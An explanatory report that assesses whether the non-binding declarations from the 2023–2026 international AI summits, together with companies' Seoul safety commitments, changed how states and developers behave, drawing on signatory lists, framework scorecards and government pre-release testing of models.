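# Do non-binding AI summit declarations change what states and companies do?

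## What the four summits agreed and which states signed

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Political leaders, company executives and researchers took part, and each summit produced at least one non-binding declaration. Governments or companies endorse these declarations publicly, but they have no legal duty to follow them and face no penalty for ignoring them. The first summit dealt with the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By the fourth, the agenda included job skills, energy, science and economic growth. The series moves to Geneva in 2027.

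People who follow the summits disagree about whether these texts changed anyone's conduct. The answer depends on how much the signers promised, and much of what they signed contains no promise that anyone could later show was broken.

### Bletchley and Seoul

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 suggested a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The summit took place about four years later than the committee had proposed, and on a different subject. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 increased worries about catastrophic risk, Rishi Sunak's government invited states and companies to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The aim, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to "identify next steps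 for the safe development of frontier AI".

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. Their commitments were much weaker than this warning. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, and to build "respective risk-based policies" that could differ from country to country. They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require it. The closest they came to a checkable commitment was a resolve to support an international network of safety research, with no budget or date attached, and a hope of meeting again in 2024.

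On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, together with the heads of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, endorsed a further statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), on how governments and developers should work together. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, was not in this group.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. The government texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), come closer to describing actions. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test AI models. A government can keep its word on this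 without doing anything new, because the work it endorsed was already under way. In an annex, the leaders also stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

Ministers from 27 countries, along with the EU, went further on one point. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless reduced, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the following summit in France. The plan specified what they would produce and by when, though the word "ambition" left them free not to deliver. The statement from the French summit contains no thresholds.

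The summit text that is easiest to check came from companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. This is a public policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, a company would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

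Companies could also change their approach later if they explained the change publicly, and they could withhold commercially sensitive details. Still, outsiders can check whether a framework exists, when it appeared and whether it contains thresholds, and several groups have since graded the companies on these points.

### From safety to action to impact

The summits changed in both stated focus and size. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, while later ones in Paris and New Delhi were called the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance as 100 people at Bletchley, just over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, the first of the summits not limited to invited guests.

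President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The first priority in the closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signers, is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". Other priorities concern jobs, the environment and "Making innovation in AI thrive", and the signers wanted to encourage investment in sustainable AI systems. Safety appears in the list as one of several adjectives, including "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and again in a paragraph where the signers praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not use the word "frontier".

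The Paris text did include initiatives whose existence can be checked. Its signers reported the launch of a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. These initiatives have little to do with severe risks from frontier models, which the summits had been set up to address fifteen months earlier.

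India broadened the agenda further. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, described three goals to the news site Transformer: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms, particularly for the Global South. Safety stayed on the agenda in one of seven working groups. But Singh said in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over two years "the worst has not come true".

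The framing was also political. As Alanoca and Okolo describe it, the Indian government championed "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China that want their own say. Talk of "AI sovereignty" accompanied this, meaning roughly a country's ability to run and control the AI it depends on rather than leave that to a foreign supplier. A summit about access offers such states more than one about the models of a few American and Chinese companies.

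The resulting declaration makes so few demands that a state could hardly break it. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) gives the full text, in which signers "take note" six times, of items including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions. The text describes most of these as voluntary, and the charter as "voluntary and non-binding". On security, the signers recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of testing tools, the Trusted AI Commons. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

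### Who signed, and why

The table below, based on the official lists, shows which texts were signed by the three states that matter most to the series. Britain founded the series, and most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. The last row is a later text from outside the series.

| Text | Endorsers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
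| Bletchley safety-testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | Yes | Yes | Yes |
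| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries at first, 9 on a later list | No | On the later list only | No |

The number of New Delhi endorsements changed over a few days. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China, when the text came out late on the Saturday. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported that about 118 countries had taken part in the summit, so a fair number seem to have attended without endorsing even this text. Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine endorsed it.

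The US position changed with its president. Under Joe Biden, the US signed at Bletchley and Seoul and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The Paris summit took place within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office, and the US gave no immediate reason for not signing, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The administration made a fuller argument later, in its AI plan of July 2025 and a speech at the UN Security Council that September, both cited in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. According to the plan, international efforts tend towards "burdensome regulations" and come under growing Chinese influence. In the speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

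Five months after that speech, the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The most likely reason is that the text includes sovereignty, adoption and voluntary industry measures but no regulator, though this is an inference from the wording. The administration does not object to non-binding declarations as such, since it launched its own in December 2025 for Pax Silica, a US-led group of states concerned with supply chains for chips and AI. That declaration had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

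Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is harder to explain because it had founded the series and still cited the Seoul text as an achievement of its joint chairmanship. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, whose Labour government had replaced Sunak's in 2024, said that Britain would only join "initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". According to Pineau and colleagues, the spokesperson also said that discussions were continuing and that Britain was joining other initiatives, but did not identify any clause as the obstacle. A year later Britain endorsed the much less substantial New Delhi text.

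China signed at every summit except Seoul, where it joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministerial statement. The leaders' group at Seoul had the same members as the group behind the safety-testing statement at Bletchley the year before, so China's absence from the Seoul Declaration continued an existing arrangement. A Chinese diplomat's warning at the UN in 2025 that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations" would fit that absence reasonably well. It does not fit China's absence from the ministerial statement, whose signers included Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia and India, and there seems to be no good public explanation for that one. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not the ministerial statement.

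According to CSIS, China has instead consistently favoured UN bodies, where developing countries have a seat and consensus rules would dilute American influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a World Internet Conference report from November 2025, argues for a UN-centred system and presents China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a contribution to it. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) recounts that twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, and that President Xi Jinping promised the organization would help align rules and technical standards. No Western state joined. Participants in an expert dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organization was more about optics than clear commitments.

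### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron returned to the original subject with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it at a meeting in the Élysée Palace, which many participants joined by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the countries as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the US did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

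The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same six countries and ten companies, and notes that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Late signatures would explain the extra countries but not the missing company. The wording also differs. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

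The Call is closer in substance to Seoul than to New Delhi, and its signers cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signers agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. An outsider could check several of these items, but none has a deadline, and the signers set no common limit on risk. They promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" but leave national authorities to establish or recognise those standards.

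### Three questions for the evidence

A signature shows only what the signer intended, or wanted to appear to intend, at the time, so the first question about any of these promises is whether the signer kept it. This report calls that follow-through. It can be judged only when a promise is specific enough to be broken. The Seoul commitments and the ministers' plan for threshold proposals are specific enough, but most of the New Delhi text is not.

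A summit influences a signer only if the signer acts because of it, which is much harder to establish than whether a promise was kept. The Paris signers, for example, supported a UN dialogue and scientific panel. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, and all 193 member states had a seat at the dialogue's first session in July 2026. But UN members had already committed themselves to both bodies in September 2024, five months before Paris, and the Paris signers only "reaffirmed" that commitment. The promise was fully kept, but there is no sign that the summit influenced the outcome. The same is likely true in many other cases, because governments and companies are most willing to sign what they already intend to do.

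Finally, judging whether a change lasted requires checking the same signer repeatedly, long after the summit. The United States reversed its position in the nine months between Seoul and Paris because voters had elected a different president, and nothing in either Seoul text prevented the reversal. A company can likewise publish a framework on time and weaken it a year later.

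## Scores of how far companies kept their written promises

Several groups have scored the companies that signed the Seoul commitments on their promises to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, set risk thresholds and stay below them. The results seem to conflict because the groups measured different things. Companies score fairly well on whether they published a framework, but badly on whether it contains firm commitments. Outsiders can see very little of what a company does when one of its models approaches a threshold.

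### Who published a framework, and when

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung fall in between. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for on-device AI, which seems unlikely to cause catastrophic risk.

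At least two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in mid-2026. Outside reviewers found none when they graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. METR lists none of the three Chinese signers among the companies that have published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul text, have no framework either, so signing seems to have made no difference to whether Chinese developers published one.

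Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published harsher grades for the sixteen original signers. The highest was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and the group found vague risk thresholds even at OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta failed by this standard but passed in METR's count, which considered only whether a company had published a framework.

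A little over half of the signers kept the promise to publish, some of them late. Dates are almost the only evidence for judging whether the summit caused this.

Four companies had safety policies before they signed the commitments, which suggests that the commitments did not prompt those policies. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies before they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). However, Google DeepMind released its policy only days before the Seoul summit and may well have had the summit in mind. Magic published its policy in 2024 and signed on 7 February 2025, when, as MLex (2025) reported, Britain added Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list. The UK government allowed for existing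 policies when it announced the commitments, asking companies for frameworks "where they have not done so already".

Other companies published after signing. Naver did so in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI followed in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, though xAI published only a draft. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the same month by chance, and no law required one at that point. The Paris deadline is the obvious explanation, and this timing is probably the best evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced anyone.

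Their influence is less clear. Some of the six might have published a few months later anyway, because the EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August 2025. A deadline can also explain when a document was published without explaining its contents.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR also recorded which elements each framework contains. Three of these elements closely match the Seoul text, and the last row of this table combines METR's lists for them.

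| Signers with this on paper, December 2025 | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A published safety framework | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| All three elements in one framework | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework has none of the three elements. It covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are important but are not the risks governments had gathered to discuss.

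Even these figures are generous, because METR recorded whether each element was present without grading it. For example, METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision. They considered its thresholds effectively non-binding.

The signers also disagree about how much harm is too much, which the Seoul text let each of them decide. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no number.

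The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

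A score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promise, because the criteria include much that an aviation regulator would expect but Seoul never asked for. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so they added a comparison that does not depend on other industries. They took the best score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion and calculated that a company adopting all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. Some AI company has already put each of these practices in writing, so it is hard to argue that the median is low because nothing better is practical.

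The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for the role of internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

Some of the weaknesses bear directly on the Seoul text, in which the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so in many cases an outsider could not show that a company had crossed its own threshold. Most wrote that they "may consider" big steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who would decide.

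SaferAI scored documents, and a company may do more or less than its document requires. There is little evidence of what companies actually do, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in a Future of Life Institute survey that it had implemented most of the safeguards in its policy. The institute lists Meta at the same stage and describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing their frameworks two years after the Seoul summit.

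### Promises that weakened

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies revised their published frameworks in ways that made commitments less specific or less strict, without clear justification. Weakening a framework without explaining why breaks the Seoul commitments in a way that an explained change does not.

Anthropic's original policy, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version without that commitment and explained the change.

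Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its pause commitment, most of them about other companies. It said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would then set the pace (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with provisions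 for external review, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful one take the lead. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. And by 2026 its main American competitors had all signed a text agreeing not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. If Anthropic had expected them to keep that agreement, its own commitment would not have been unilateral. Its reasoning suggests that Anthropic, a leading signer, had little confidence that the other signers would keep their promises.

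Anthropic may have broken its own commitments without breaking the ones it made in Seoul. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its own. The strongest Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy, is in the fourth paragraph of the text, and in AGORA's copy the companies reserve the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs as long as they publish their reasons. Read literally, this would let Anthropic drop that promise and still comply with the Seoul commitments.

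The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Google had warned by the time of the Paris summit, in its February 2025 framework, that it might follow its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, so it is not a neutral judge. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the grading penalises developers who release their models openly and leave customers to add the controls they need. This is a reason to be careful with the letter grades, but there is less reason to doubt the finding about pauses, because anyone can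 compare an old policy with a new one.

Companies that weakened their written promises did not always act less cautiously. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026, developers judged some of their own models too consequential to release without tight restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted its release during the same six months in which it gave up its commitment to pause.

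### The 2023 White House commitments

The nearest comparison to Seoul is a set of eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023. They included red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, watermarking AI-generated content, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Sixteen companies eventually signed.

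*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group.

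Only two of the sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing information with government, a score of 12.5%. They got it for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, direct access to their models to assess risks. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers did not count membership because they found no evidence that companies used it to give the government anything non-public. They also did not count selling AI systems to government or testifying in Congress.

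The other fourteen companies may still have shared information privately. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of sharing, and the companies had not promised to publish any. The watermarking scores, on the other hand, are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks, but several of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and both figures remain in the conference proceedings version. Only the lower figure can be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average could be at most 20.8%. With either figure, this commitment had the worst results, though companies have some reason not to publish details of their security.

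Earlier signers scored higher, but this is weak evidence that signing influenced them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Two months can hardly explain such a gap when both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, and their figures support this. Six of the first seven signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but did not belong to the forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. One company is not much evidence, but Inflection's score suggests that the kind of company mattered more than the date of signing.

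The study can't show that signing changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report a few months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

### The G7 code and the 2026 White House accord

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven commitments. A reporting scheme followed in February 2025. Companies answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute found substantive reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the nine developers in its index. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which also have their headquarters in G7 countries, had submitted nothing.

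The companies that reported were the same three that had safety frameworks before Seoul. They describe their own practices, and the scheme relies on publicity to keep them honest, leaving any checking to readers. The reports make companies easier to compare, but a reader cannot tell from a questionnaire whether an answer is true.

A newer American agreement does at least involve auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The deadlines came about two months later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal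 controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards for their audits are settled.

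## What governments built and whether companies let them test models

When the Bletchley summit closed, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, praised "the lasting processes we have set in motion". Three years later the main institutions still exist, though some have changed substantially, and the leading developers often let governments test their models before release. The history shows whether each institution began before or after the summit and whether it survived, but not what governments would have built without a summit. Still, if an institution's work began before the summit, the summit can at most have changed how that work developed.

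### The British institute and the science report

Sunak launched UK AISI on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, but most of it already existed. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate models. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and its advisory board moved to the new institute. Six days later, the civil servant Emran Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the budget was £100 million over two financial years, with funding at the same level until the end of the decade (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

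Britain would therefore probably have had a testing body without the summit. But Mian called the summit "an important test for us", because the taskforce had to prepare early findings for the roundtables. The event gave the team a deadline and an international audience, which may have helped it become permanent.

The institute also survived the change of government to Labour, which renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. In 2023 its remit had ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of human control, but the government now said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team, after about a year, as one of the largest in the world.

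The International AI Safety Report resulted more directly from the Bletchley summit. Countries there agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in time for the next summit. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this was the first international process of its kind, and cautiously compared it to the UN's climate panel. Governments would nominate the experts, mostly academics, and the report would make no recommendations.

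Bengio's group delivered an interim report in May 2024, in time for Seoul, and a full report before Paris. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. DSIT, the British technology department, told Parliament that the first full report "delivers on the mandate" from Bletchley, and UK AISI hosted the report's secretariat. This is the clearest case of a summit agreement leading to something new, probably because the agreement specified a product, a chair and a date.

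It is harder to say whether the report changed what anyone did. UK AISI used the interim version to help decide which risks to test for. The institute also followed through on some of the Seoul ministers' plan by starting work on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it cited their statement as a reason.

### The American institute and the network

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the institute and its British counterpart among the summit's major tangible outcomes. The summit may well explain the date of the announcement, but it explains less of the policy, since Biden had signed an executive order two days earlier that gave the Commerce Department work on testing AI.

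The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and gave it the added job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a weak organisation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

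Its officials now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politics will bias the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and influence. The centre has survived and still has a role in testing frontier models before deployment, which could count as a Bletchley success, but outsiders can no longer read its findings.

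At the Seoul summit, leaders said they aimed to connect AI safety institutes, and within six months the resulting network held its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have jointly tested the same models in several languages, and later tested AI agents, partly to find out why different testers get different results.

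In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States, which had hosted and led the first meeting, remained a member. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. The network works mostly on methods, and membership does not give any government a right to see a company's model.

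### Did companies ever promise access?

Pre-deployment access, where a government body tests a model before its public release, also began before the summit. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

In November he went further. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes him describing "a historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to have their next generation of models tested for the most extreme risks before deployment. When an MP pressed him, he said the agreement was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

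The published text is weaker than either man's description. In *Safety Testing*, the governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but no sentence commits a company to hand over a model. The text also gives the leading role to each developer's home government, which is to ensure that someone outside the company evaluates models "developed within their countries" and to work with other governments "as appropriate". Under the Seoul commitments, each company is likewise to consider evaluations by its home government (the US government for OpenAI and Anthropic) and by bodies that government deems appropriate.

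The companies may have promised more in private. Clifford said that officials were negotiating access agreements with the three developers, which he called "very complex documents". The companies also did not publicly correct Sunak, though contradicting a prime minister at his own summit would have been awkward. A company that later refused a test may have broken a private or verbal promise, but nobody can show from the text alone that it broke a public one.

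### Testing from 2024 to early 2026

In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given UK AISI pre-release access. OpenAI and Meta had not given it access to their upcoming models, according to four people close to the matter. Anthropic had released new models in March without a British test, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's Nick Clegg said the company's main relationship was with the US institute.

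Some people who followed the matter later said that the story was very wrong and that other companies were also sharing models. They cited private conversations with staff at UK AISI and at one of the companies. These accounts are second-hand and hard to check because of the secrecy about unreleased models.

Testing models before release was difficult in practice. UK AISI says its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and a full study with outside experts can take several weeks more. Clifford had warned MPs that developers would face commercial pressure to release early, because a model has no customers while it is being tested.

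Access became more regular later in 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute covering models before and after release, and the British and American institutes then jointly tested new models from both companies. UK AISI reported "several pre-deployment tests" in its first year. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some of them after release, according to a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

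Some of this testing affected the models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic gave government researchers early versions of its systems and internal security information, then changed its safeguards in response to what they found. This is better evidence of changed conduct than signing a declaration, but the change resulted from the testing arrangement and only indirectly, if at all, from the summit text.

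In 2025 the complaints were about Google DeepMind, the company that came out best in Politico's account. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an "experimental" model and published safety documentation only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, says the worry was about "a novel way to release new models". If an experimental release does not count as deployment, a company can keep its promises about deployment while the public is already using the model. Hersey adds that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were still sharing models with testing bodies in both countries.

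In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that UK AISI had received Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also given it their latest models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, answering that the government "does not give a running commentary" on access because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

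The government has not applied this rule very consistently. In July, Narayan himself told Parliament that the institute had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not name xAI or Meta. If officials confirm successful access but not refusals, the public record will make companies look more cooperative than they are.

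### The withheld models of 2026

The table lists the main releases of 2026 for which there is some public evidence.

| Model | Date | UK AISI access before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Yes | Ministers' statements and published test results |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes | The Cabinet Office |
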